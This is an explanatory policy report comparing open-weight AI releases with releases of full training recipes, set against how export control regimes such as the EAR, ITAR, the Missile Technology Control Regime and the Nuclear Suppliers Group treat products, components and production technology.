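# Releasing AI Model Weights and Releasing the Means to Reproduce Them

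## What is handed over when an AI model is released

A large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable values called weights. A training program sets them by running the model on a great many examples and adjusting the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. After training, anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the layout that fixes how the values combine) and suitable computers can run the model without needing anything more from the developer.

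Many AI developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. A few also publish the data, code and tools that other people could use to train a comparable model. Those materials, plus the practical skill to use them, are the means to reproduce the model. The training recipe is the written part of those means: the data mixture, the settings, the order of the training stages and the training code.

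### How a model is made and what each stage leaves behind

Developers and data workers first collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out content the model should not learn from, sometimes including dangerous technical knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). This stage produces a dataset and the code used to build it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, assembled 9 trillion cleaned tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Olmo 3 models and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from them (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Someone who receives only the dataset can search it, check it for bias or copyrighted text, and study the material a model would be trained on. To train a model on it, they still need training code and a large number of chips.

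Pretraining, the next stage, uses most of the computing power. The model learns general patterns of language and fact from the dataset. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. Ai2 split this stage for Olmo 3 into a long run on general text, a "midtraining" run on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a short run on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs.

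During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points. A recipient can run a checkpoint like any other set of weights, but it is mainly useful for resuming training. After launching Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 resumed the last training run of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI training). According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* release page, the extra training led to gains of 20 points or more on one test of instruction following. An outsider with the same checkpoint, data and code could in principle have done the same. With only the checkpoint, they would have had to find their own data and write their own training setup.

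Training code is useful even without weights. In October 2026 Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models (models that use only some of their parts on any given token), as a separate release. Anyone with data and chips can use such code to train a new model, and it saves them a good deal of engineering.

Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. Developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of human labour. It produces specialised datasets and the final weights. A recipient who has another base model could use the datasets to train it.

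Of the items that can be released, the final weights are the most useful on their own. Besides running them, a recipient can fine-tune them, compress them or merge them with other models. NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency within the US Commerce Department, noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that such changes usually take far less knowledge and computing power than training from scratch. The weights alone are not enough, however, if a source in the training data turns out to be fraudulent or someone withdraws consent for its use. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no simple way to remove one piece of information from a trained model without retraining the whole model. A recipient who has only the weights cannot do that retraining, however much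 computing power they have, because they do not have the rest of the training data.

Inference code, the program that loads the weights and turns an input into an output, does nothing without the weights. Documentation, such as a technical report, can explain the architecture and list the test results, but even a competent reader would still have to build everything it describes.

Developers test a model throughout its development, because test results decide which data and settings they keep. Ai2 wanted to make those decisions with small, cheap models, but small models score no better than chance on many tests. Ettinger and colleagues therefore grouped related tasks, found substitute measures that register progress at small scale, and dropped some of the noisiest tests. The resulting test suite can't produce a model by itself, but it saves computing power for anyone training one, because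 they can discard bad ideas before paying for a full run. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) reports that when Ai2 later trained five small models with the same recipe, a trend line through the four smaller ones predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points.

No download includes the experience of the staff who trained the model. They know which warning signs matter and which settings to try next, and written instructions convey only part of that knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to the evaluation of their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure includes crashes and other engineering trouble, but not substantial changes of method or new research ideas, which they say could have lengthened the schedule considerably.

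Computing power does not come with the download either, and for large models it is the biggest thing missing. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, in about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The largest, with 2.7 billion, took about a week on sixteen such machines. A university department with a complete recipe might be able to train the smallest. A leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so very few organisations could immediately use a complete recipe for one.

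### An open-weight release beside a fully open one

Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Olmo 3 32B, from Ai2, are fair to compare because both were released in 2025 and have 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's own tests, the updated reasoning version of Olmo, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 95.4 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 scored higher on a programming test (90.2 to 83.3) and on graduate-level science questions (67.3 to 57.5). Someone who only wants to run a model gets a broadly similar tool from either developer, with some advantage to Qwen 3 outside mathematics.

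| Item | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Base model, before post-training | Not published | Published |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not part of the usual open-weight release | Published for the stages of training |
| Training data | Pretraining and midtraining data not disclosed | Training mixes, larger source pools and post-training sets published |
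| Training and data-processing code | Not part of the usual open-weight release | Published |
| Training logs and test suite | Not part of the usual open-weight release | Published |
| Computing power | Recipient must supply it | Recipient must supply it |
| Experienced staff | Remain with Alibaba | Remain with Ai2 |

Ettinger and colleagues report the specific gaps in the Qwen column, and they are describing a competitor. But the gaps are consistent with Bengio and colleagues' statement that most publicly released models come without the training code or datasets. For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and software dependency behind the finished model.

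The extra items matter most to people who want to change or explain a model. With Olmo 3, a researcher can look for the training documents behind a particular piece of reasoning, or restart from an earlier checkpoint with a different data mixture. Ai2 argues that outsiders need more than the final weights to understand how a model developed. Ai2 has an interest in that claim because full openness sets it apart from other developers, but the table supports the claim for this pair.

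### What "open-weight" and "open-source" mean

The term "open source" fits AI models badly, though people often use it for any model that can be downloaded. Its settled meaning in ordinary software is that the public gets the source code, the human-written text from which a computer builds the working program, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Basdevant and colleagues name datasets, code and weights as a model's three main artefacts and ask which of them corresponds to source code. The weights are what people usually edit, but no human wrote them, and reading them explains little about the model.

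The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, gave its answer in the *Open Source AI Definition*, version 1.0 (2024). An open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share it, and the developer must supply the form of the system best suited to modification. This comes to three requirements:

- The weights and other parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves. Checkpoints and the final state of the training algorithm may be included, as examples of what this covers.
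- The complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, and the training settings.
- Information about the data, detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Under the last requirement, a developer must describe all the training data, including how it obtained, labelled and filtered them, and must list where others can find or buy any that are public or for sale. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. The Open Source Initiative defends this exception in its published answers to common questions, arguing that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the small niche of models that can be trained on fully open data. Some critics hold that releasing anything less than all the data compromises reproducibility.

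The phrase about a skilled person matters most for comparing releases because it makes the ability to build an equivalent system part of what "open source" means. A release that meets the definition therefore includes most of the training recipe along with the weights. The recipient still needs the skill and the computing power, which the definition does not require the developer to supply, so even a fully compliant release provides only part of the means to reproduce the model.

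An open-weight release has to meet a much lower standard. The Open Source Initiative describes it as publication of the final trained values without the training code or the full dataset. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe required by the Initiative's definition of open source AI. Licences also vary. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 under a licence that allowed further training and commercial use but required a separate agreement from anyone offering the model as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The weights could still be downloaded, and a licence does not prevent someone who has the weights from using them in ways it forbids.

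### Why nobody can recall a published file

A developer can delete its own copy of a published file and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have already made. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model that Mistral released in 2023 over BitTorrent. Users of this file-sharing system pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

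Removing a model from the main platforms still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to motivated actors. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands can reach them. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and the examples in its documentation all use eight GPUs. A home computer could not run it, but the hardware is well within the budget of a company or a well-funded criminal group.

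With a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software exchange messages with the model. The developer can watch for misuse, block harmful requests with separate filters, close accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or shut the model down. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 as an API preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. After that, it could no longer withdraw the model, and although it could publish an improved version, it could not make anyone adopt it.

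A downloaded model comes without the protections that ran outside it, such as filters and monitoring. Protections trained into the weights remain, but a recipient can often remove them by fine-tuning. The developer's loss of control is also part of what attracts legitimate users, since a hospital or a bank can run the model without sending confidential records to another company.

Hosting gives the developer partial control. NTIA notes that users get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, or by fine-tuning through an API where the provider allows it. A customer can also train another model on a hosted model's answers, a method known as distillation, which transfers some of the original's abilities without access to the weights.

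Published recipes are as hard to recall as published weights, since code and documents are even easier to copy. Unlike a weights file, however, a recipe can become incomplete over time. The Open Source Initiative warns that public training data may become unavailable as links break or owners take material down, so a list of sources that was once complete may have gaps a few years later.

### One norm or two

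Developers can release a model's weights without the means to reproduce them, or the reverse, as Qwen 3 and Olmo-core 3 show between them. A statute, an export control or a developer's own publication policy could therefore, in principle, treat the two kinds of release separately. Export law already distinguishes goods from the technology for making them, so it is a natural place to look for a template.

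The choice is hard because each release gives the recipient something the other does not. Anyone with enough hardware can run released weights immediately and adapt them cheaply, but they start with the abilities and data choices of one model. A recipe gives no working model until someone supplies the chips and skill, but it can then be used to train many models, and the new developer decides what to filter out of the training data. That decision affects safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material before training prevented malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the removal may also weaken useful abilities.

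Whether releasing weights and releasing the means to reproduce them should fall under one norm or two depends partly on how much of the work of building a capable model a published recipe saves. It also depends on whether weights count as a finished product, given how readily people use them to make other models.

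## How export control lists separate products, components, software and technology

Governments use lists to control exports. An exporter checks whether an item is on the list and, if so, whether its destination requires a licence. Many national lists of dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses) follow a common list agreed by the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) begins with general notes on technology and software, then lists goods by subject, starting with special materials, materials processing and electronics. The members amend it regularly, and the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) dates the latest edition to 5 December 2025. The list binds exporters only after a state writes it into law. The European Union does this through the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items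 Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which combines the Wassenaar entries with those of four other agreements on missiles, nuclear supplies, and chemical and biological weapons.

### The five groups

The US counterpart is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The list has ten subject categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The bureau's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* divides each category into the same five groups: equipment, assemblies and components (A); test, inspection and production equipment (B); materials (C); software (D); and technology (E). "Technology" here means information, so even an advanced machine does not belong in group E.

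In the entry number 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment, and the first 0 shows that national security is the main reason for the control. A 1 in that place would mean missile technology, and a 2 would mean nuclear nonproliferation. The exporter looks up each reason for control in a Country Chart to see which destinations require a licence. If no rule expressly requires a licence, the exporter can ship without one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*.

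Composites show how the five groups divide a single product. A composite is a material in which fibres or particles reinforce a surrounding substance such as resin. Manufacturers use composites for light, stiff parts like aircraft panels. The finished structure, the machines that make it, the fibres, the design software and the technology each have their own entry.

| Group | What the entry covers for composites | Entry | Licence needed on national security grounds |
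|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finished structures and laminates | 1A002 | For most countries, but not for many US allies |
| B | Equipment to make or inspect the structures or fibres | 1B001 | For most countries, but not for many US allies |
| C | Reinforcing fibres | 1C010 | For most countries, but not for many US allies |
| D | Software for developing composites | 1D002 | For every country except Canada |
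| E | Technology for developing or producing the items in groups A to C | 1E001 | For every country except Canada |

On these grounds, a US company can ship a listed panel to Germany without a licence, but it needs a licence or a licence exception to email a German manufacturer the instructions for making the panel. Some of the machines and fibres also have missile or nuclear controls, which can require licences for more destinations.

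Wassenaar's members single out some items for closer attention, and here too they treat the groups differently. CustomsMobile's *Sensitive List*, a reprint of the US version, includes certain composite structures, their fibres, the development software, and development and production technology. CustomsMobile's *Very Sensitive List*, a stricter subset, includes the structures and some of the technology but not the fibres or the software. The production machines are on neither list. A regulator can therefore set separate levels of control for a product and for each thing used to make it.

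### What counts as controlled technology

Group E depends on four defined terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* gives them these meanings:

- "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research, prototypes, pilot production and the work of turning design data into a product.
- "Production" covers every stage of making the item, including product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
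- "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. If an entry names only some of these six activities, it covers only those.
- "Required" technology is the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of an item.

Technology is the information necessary for any of these activities, in any form. It includes blueprints, formulae, models and manuals, as well as what someone says in conversation or a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. Under the definition, a modified design counts as a new item, so information about the modification is technology for developing or producing that new item.

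The word "required" greatly narrows these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer using production technologies A, B and C can reach 399 MHz at most, and needs D and E as well to reach 400, so only D and E are "required". An exporter can pass on A, B and C without triggering this control, even though the manufacturer could not make the controlled product without them.

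D and E remain controlled whatever the manufacturer uses them to make. Under the General Technology Note, which appears in both the US and Wassenaar rules, required technology stays controlled even when someone uses it for a less strictly controlled product. The 2010 edition of Global Affairs Canada's controls extends this to "any uncontrolled item". A company that wanted D and E only to make a cheaper 350 MHz product would still need permission to receive them from abroad.

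This narrowing works best when an entry sets a measurable threshold. Entry 9A610.a, which covers certain military aircraft, has no threshold for speed, range or payload. The characteristic it controls is that the aircraft is specially designed for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore counts any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use as required, "regardless of significance". The definition still excludes technology that military and civil aircraft share, but technology for a minor detail found only on the military version needs the same permission as technology for a major one.

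The US definitions also reflect the fact that the same documents are more useful to some recipients than to others. "Build-to-print technology" is production information that lets an "inherently capable" manufacturer make or repair an item from engineering drawings. It must not reveal the design method or detailed manufacturing know-how, and the manufacturer must not need the supplier's help. A less experienced manufacturer could fail with the same drawings, just as an inexperienced developer could fail with an AI training recipe.

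### What comes with an authorised sale

Under a licence exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, an exporter who has a licence for a product, or can ship it under an exception, may also supply the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, check and repair it. This minimum excludes all development and production technology, and includes "use" technology only as far as the customer needs it for safe and efficient use.

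The rule dates back to at least 1995, when a Federal Register text from the U.S. Government Publishing Office set the same limits in almost the same words. In the United States, the rule is an exception to a control that otherwise applies, whereas Global Affairs Canada treats the minimum technology as outside the control. Similarly, under the nuclear technology note in the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021*, approval to export nuclear goods also covers the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair them.

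Composites are a partial exception to the minimum-technology rule. Entry 1E002.e covers technology for repairing certain composite structures, and the General Technology Note does not let exporters send it along with a sale. This is probably because repairing a laminate involves many of the same steps as making one, so someone could learn production from a good repair manual. The rule depends on separating what a user needs to know from what a manufacturer needs to know, and for some products the two overlap.

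For software, the exporter may supply the minimum "object code" (the version a computer runs directly) needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an authorised item. That code must not improve the item's performance or add features. If a supplier sold a machine with its top speed locked in software, it could send replacement code that restores the machine to its original condition, but this rule would not cover a file that unlocks the higher speed. The exception also covers bug fixes and mass-market software, according to Casemine's copy of the text, *15 CFR 740.13* (2016).

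### The arms rules

Most US weapons controls are outside the Commerce list. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "defence articles", meaning the items on the US Munitions List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes from those regulations anything under the State Department's exclusive control.

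The ITAR treat a weapon separately from the information and help that go with it. "Technical data" is information required to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article, and includes software directly related to one. A "defence service" is assistance to a foreign person with such work, including training, in the United States or abroad. An adviser can perform a defence service even when all the information involved is already public.

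Suppose a US company sells a foreign army an armoured vehicle that is on the Munitions List. The company needs authorisation to export the vehicle, which is a defence article, and the repair manual, which is technical data. If it also sends engineers to train the army's mechanics, it normally needs the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement. The agreement covers defence services and the disclosure of technical data. It can also cover assembly of the vehicle abroad, as long as the company conveys no production rights or manufacturing know-how.

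If the army's government wants to build the vehicles itself, the company needs a manufacturing licence agreement, in which a US person authorises a foreign person to manufacture defence articles abroad using technical data, articles or services from the United States. The agreement also covers data the manufacturer already has from an earlier US export, so the company cannot avoid needing one by sending the drawings first under another approval and granting the right to build later.

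The ITAR control practical skill more directly than the Commerce rules do. A skilled engineer who spends six months in a foreign factory may perform a defence service without handing over any documents. The Commerce rules do restrict some activities by US persons, such as support for missile programmes and weapons of mass destruction, but most of their controls apply to goods, software and information. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) divides controls differently, putting military goods, software and technology in a single schedule.

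### When a component shares the control on the whole

The Commerce rules distinguish an "end item", which is ready for its intended use once it has fuel or ammunition, from a "component", which is useful only together with an end item. A car is an end item, and its engine and battery are components. In many entries, a component shares the end item's status only if it is "specially designed" for a listed item.

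The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out a two-step test for whether an item is "specially designed." The first step covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function described in the control list entry. It also covers a part for use in or with a listed item. The Bureau contrasts a garage door opener with a device for setting off explosives. Both send a coded signal that makes another piece of equipment act, but only the detonating device has the range, advanced encoding and specific signals that the controlled function needs.

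Taken alone, the first step would catch almost every part of a listed machine, so the second step releases many of them. The main grounds for release are:

- The part is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form, as a part of an unlisted product already in production.
- The developer intended it for both listed and unlisted products.
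- The developer made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

A gasket used in both a listed tractor and an ordinary pickup truck can be excluded from control in this way. Excluding a part based on the developer's intentions requires documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. Two parts that do much the same job can therefore have different status because one manufacturer kept better records.

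Some entries name specific parts, while others have a catch-all paragraph. Entry 9A610.x, for instance, covers parts specially designed for military aircraft without naming them. Such a part can belong to the Commerce list even if it goes into an aircraft on the State Department's Munitions List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, technology required to make that part then falls under Commerce entry 9E610, provided it is unclassified and the Munitions List does not name it.

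Control can also pass from a component to the product that contains it. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies US rules to foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value. The limit is usually 25%, but it is 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A $1 million foreign machine containing $200,000 of controlled US parts would usually be free of these rules if sold to Brazil, but subject to them if sold to Iran. Most kinds of US military components bring a foreign product under the rules, however small their share of its value, if the product is going to a country under a US arms embargo.

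Similar percentages apply to foreign technology that draws on US technology, but certain gas-turbine technology has no minimum percentage once someone abroad has redrawn, used or even consulted it. Tracing information in a product is much harder than counting parts because information leaves less visible evidence. US rules also cover some foreign goods that contain no US parts, because their makers used specified US technology or software, or a factory that is the product of such technology.

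### Deemed exports and two kinds of code

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". An engineer can release technology by explaining a process, sending a document, or letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn how it works. A company may therefore need a licence before a foreign employee joins a project.

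The destination depends on the person's nationality, which the two US regimes determine differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance guide for staff, says the EAR use the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, along with any country of permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would normally be treated as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR the same release would be an export to both China and Canada.

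The EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. A reader can see from source code how a program works and can change it fairly easily. Someone with only the object code can run the program but will find it much harder to learn from. A US company can therefore let a foreign employee in the United States use a controlled program, but may need a licence to let the same employee read its source code. Sending the object code abroad is an ordinary export.

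The Bureau of Industry and Security defines export separately for encryption software, and applies the definition equally to the source and object code it covers. Sending either abroad is an export, and so is transferring it to a foreign embassy in the United States. Putting the code on a website that people abroad can reach is also an export, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions or the code meets the separate conditions for publicly available encryption.

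For information in general, the rules depend more on who can read it than on where it is stored. A company can keep unclassified technology on foreign servers without exporting it if the files are end-to-end encrypted to the required standard and the company does not intentionally store them in an arms-embargoed country. Anyone who shares a password knowing that it would give someone unauthorised access to the files needs the same authorisation as for sharing the contents.

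### Function, performance and form

Whether an object is a product or production equipment depends on its function, and it can be both. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives milling machines, along with ships and aircraft, as examples of end items, but the Commerce list puts controlled machine tools in group B, with production equipment. The manufacturer sells a milling machine as a finished product, and the customer uses it to make other things. Function also decides most questions about components, and a part's design history is evidence of what it was for.

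Listed items usually differ in performance from similar ones that anyone can export. Fibres qualify by their strength and stiffness relative to their weight, and computers by how many calculations they can perform. Through the definition of "required", these product thresholds also determine which technology is controlled. Where an entry describes only a purpose, such as military use, there is no threshold to apply, so the technology control relies on function instead.

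Export control lists use form to distinguish source code from object code, and instructions a computer can execute from information for people. Form can matter even when the content is identical. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, while the same code on a disk is subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions for public availability. The US entry for AI model weights is 4E091, where the E indicates the technology group.

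## Why some regimes guard production capability more strictly than the product

Control lists specify which exports need a licence, and governments decide separately whether to grant one. For missiles and nuclear technology, supplier governments have agreed guidelines on when to refuse, and these are stricter about exporting production facilities than about exporting what those facilities make. The main treaty on conventional weapons leaves out production almost entirely.

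### Missiles and missile factories

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. It now has 35 members. Its most sensitive group of items, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to the MTCR's summary, Category I also includes the facilities for producing these systems.

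Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, member governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" any Category I transfer, whatever its purpose. They can still approve one, but only rarely, and only if the recipient government gives binding assurances and the supplier government takes responsibility for how the item is used. Until further notice, members will not authorise the transfer of Category I production facilities to anyone, even under these conditions.

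The idea of refusing to export whole factories goes back to the regime's origins. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Richard Speier's history of the negotiations. In 1983 a US Defense Department working group based the 500 kg payload figure on an estimate of the lightest nuclear payload that new nuclear states were likely to develop. It based the 300 km range figure on the geography of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. The group proposed a ban on exporting complete missiles, complete plants for making them and possibly major subsystems. A country that wanted missiles would then have to build them from smaller pieces, which the group expected to be difficult. CSIS gives another reason for stricter controls on factories: they help create new suppliers.

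The guidelines call for design and production technology to get as much scrutiny as the equipment it relates to, as far as national law allows. The drawings for a missile therefore face roughly the same presumption of denial as the missile, which is less strict than the flat refusal that applies to the plant.

Members also try to control copies. Where a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the recipient government must promise not to modify or replicate the item without the supplier's consent, and not to pass on the item or any "replicas" or "derivatives". If a larger system contains a Category I item, the whole system counts as Category I unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate that item. So a finished product can fall under this stricter category partly because a buyer could copy something inside it.

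The United States has loosened its missile export policy several times while keeping the rule on factories. In 2018 it proposed that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime relax controls on some slower drones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the proposal would not have changed controls on complete production facilities or on technology for developing and producing complete systems. The United States adopted a similar policy on its own in 2020, and in September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

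President Biden's January 2025 memorandum went further for some partners, allowing case-by-case review of certain missiles, drones and space launchers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) states that this support excludes complete production facilities with everything necessary to make a Category I system independently. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, expect the new policy to bring more licensed production and joint development with allies. Because the exclusion covers only facilities for independent production, an ally might make many parts of a missile under such an arrangement and still depend on the United States for the rest.

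CSIS argues that the regime has become self-defeating. When the United States refused to sell drones, countries such as Turkey, South Korea and Israel developed their own industries, and China found buyers for drones without American-style restrictions on use. In February 2022 Ukraine was flying Turkish drones. CSIS wants the United States to share both missiles and missile technology more freely with allies.

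This is a serious objection to refusing finished products, since a customer who cannot buy something has a reason to learn to make it. It is a weaker objection to refusing factories, since a US-supplied plant would have given Turkey and South Korea production capability sooner. Both countries also had other motives for building arms industries, so it is hard to know how much American refusals contributed.

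### Nuclear fuel and the plants that make it

The contrast between product and production is sharper for nuclear energy, because governments encourage trade in the product. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Enrichment plants make it by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used fuel. Both kinds of plant can serve a civilian programme, but they can also supply material for weapons.

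The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), agreed by governments that export nuclear goods, ask suppliers to help countries obtain nuclear material for peaceful uses and to encourage them to buy fuel services on the international market. But the guidelines ask suppliers not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient meets minimum criteria. These include full compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with the supplier on safeguards, non-explosive use and retransfer. Even then, suppliers should encourage the recipient to accept a plant with supplier or multinational involvement instead of a purely national one.

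The guidelines also describe how to sell a working enrichment plant without selling the ability to build another. For technology that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid transferring the "enabling" design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable, and should seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The buyer still receives the information its regulator needs and the information needed to install and run the plant safely.

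France's Georges Besse II plant enriches uranium with centrifuges from a separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, which keeps the manufacturing technology to itself. People in the industry call this a black-box arrangement. It protects a valuable commercial secret and limits the number of places from which the secret could leak. It can hardly be meant to keep France from building a bomb, since France has had nuclear weapons since 1960.

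The US minimum-technology rule similarly distinguishes operating from manufacturing, but the sale of a uranium enrichment plant depends entirely on that distinction, because it works only if operators cannot learn to build the machines by running them. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20% and, where practicable, design it so that it cannot.

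The rule has exceptions. Partners in a joint enrichment venture may share enabling technology among themselves if they agree to. Companies or states may also develop a new enrichment method together, but the black-box terms apply to transfers of the resulting plants no later than when a prototype starts operating. A recipient needs the first supplier's consent to transfer an enrichment plant of the same type derived from the original. The Nuclear Suppliers Group words most of these provisions as what suppliers "should" do, and each government applies them through its own law.

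### The Arms Trade Treaty and the gap for licensed production

Unlike the two sets of guidelines, *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) binds the states that join it, but it covers much less of the production process. It applies to eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms. It also requires states to control exports of ammunition for these weapons, and of parts "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" them. No article deals with technology, factories or manufacturing licences.

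Holtom (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, reports that negotiators generally understood the clause on parts as a way to stop exporters from avoiding the treaty by shipping weapons as kits. Many states also read it as covering parts specially designed for military use. But a company could send a foreign manufacturer a complete set of drawings, and a team to explain them, without exporting anything the treaty covers.

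An early draft listed "manufacture under foreign licence" and "technology transfer" among the activities to control, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), but neither is in the final list. Alley's *Firing Blanks* also concludes that the treaty does not cover licensed production abroad. The clause on kits could still cover a shipment of parts under such a licence.

What the treaty asks exporters to assess partly explains the omission. A state must refuse a sale if it knows the arms would be used for genocide or certain war crimes, and must otherwise weigh the risk that they would contribute to serious abuses. These questions are much easier to answer for 200 rifles going to a particular police force than for a rifle factory whose output over thirty years will go to buyers nobody has yet identified. But that difficulty could equally be a reason to treat factories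 more strictly, and the omission probably owes as much to bargaining as to principle. Small Arms Survey reports that some exporting states wanted to limit their duties to what they were already doing.

National rules cover much of what the treaty leaves out. Holtom estimates that at least 38 of the treaty's members draw on the European Union's military list or the Wassenaar munitions list, both of which include technology.

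| What the recipient would get | Missile regime, Category I | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Strong presumption of denial | Access to nuclear fuel encouraged, under safeguards | Allowed after a risk assessment, unless prohibited |
| A complete plant | No authorisation | Restraint and minimum criteria for enrichment and reprocessing | No provision |
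| Design and production technology | As much scrutiny as the equipment | Enabling enrichment technology withheld where practicable | No provision |
| The right to make copies | Only with the supplier's consent | Established enrichment plants sold on terms that prevent replication | No provision |

### A licence to build fighters

Arms manufacturers often sell production rights in stages, because a customer may want local jobs and skills as much as the weapon. The supplier can still hold back important capabilities and rights, sometimes for years. In 1996 Russia licensed China's Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to build 200 Su-27 fighters, which China calls the J-11. Shenyang received kits and learned to assemble them and to make a growing share of the airframe, but Russia continued to supply the engines and did not give Shenyang the right to export the finished aircraft.

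Shenyang built roughly half of the planned fighters and stopped in the mid-2000s. It then produced its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese electronics and eventually Chinese engines, despite Russian complaints about copying. China still builds fighters descended from the licensed design, although the original licence no longer has any practical effect.

Russia kept some influence over China by withholding some parts, and China continued to buy Russian engines for other fighters for years after learning to build the airframe. But Russia could not take back the skills that Shenyang's workforce had acquired, and the contract terms on exports and numbers did little to restrain China, which regarded the aircraft as its own.

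### China's controls on making batteries and magnets

A government can also restrict production capability for commercial reasons. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in products such as electric motors and wind turbines. It had long banned the export of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, and in December 2023 it extended the ban to technology for making the magnets. In July 2025 it began requiring a licence to export technology for making certain battery cathode materials and for processing lithium.

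Chinese companies kept selling batteries and magnets in large quantities. A foreign carmaker could buy a million battery cells from China more easily than it could get the process for making their cathodes. But in April 2025 China also began to require licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. That October it announced licensing for some high-performance batteries, then suspended the measure for a year.

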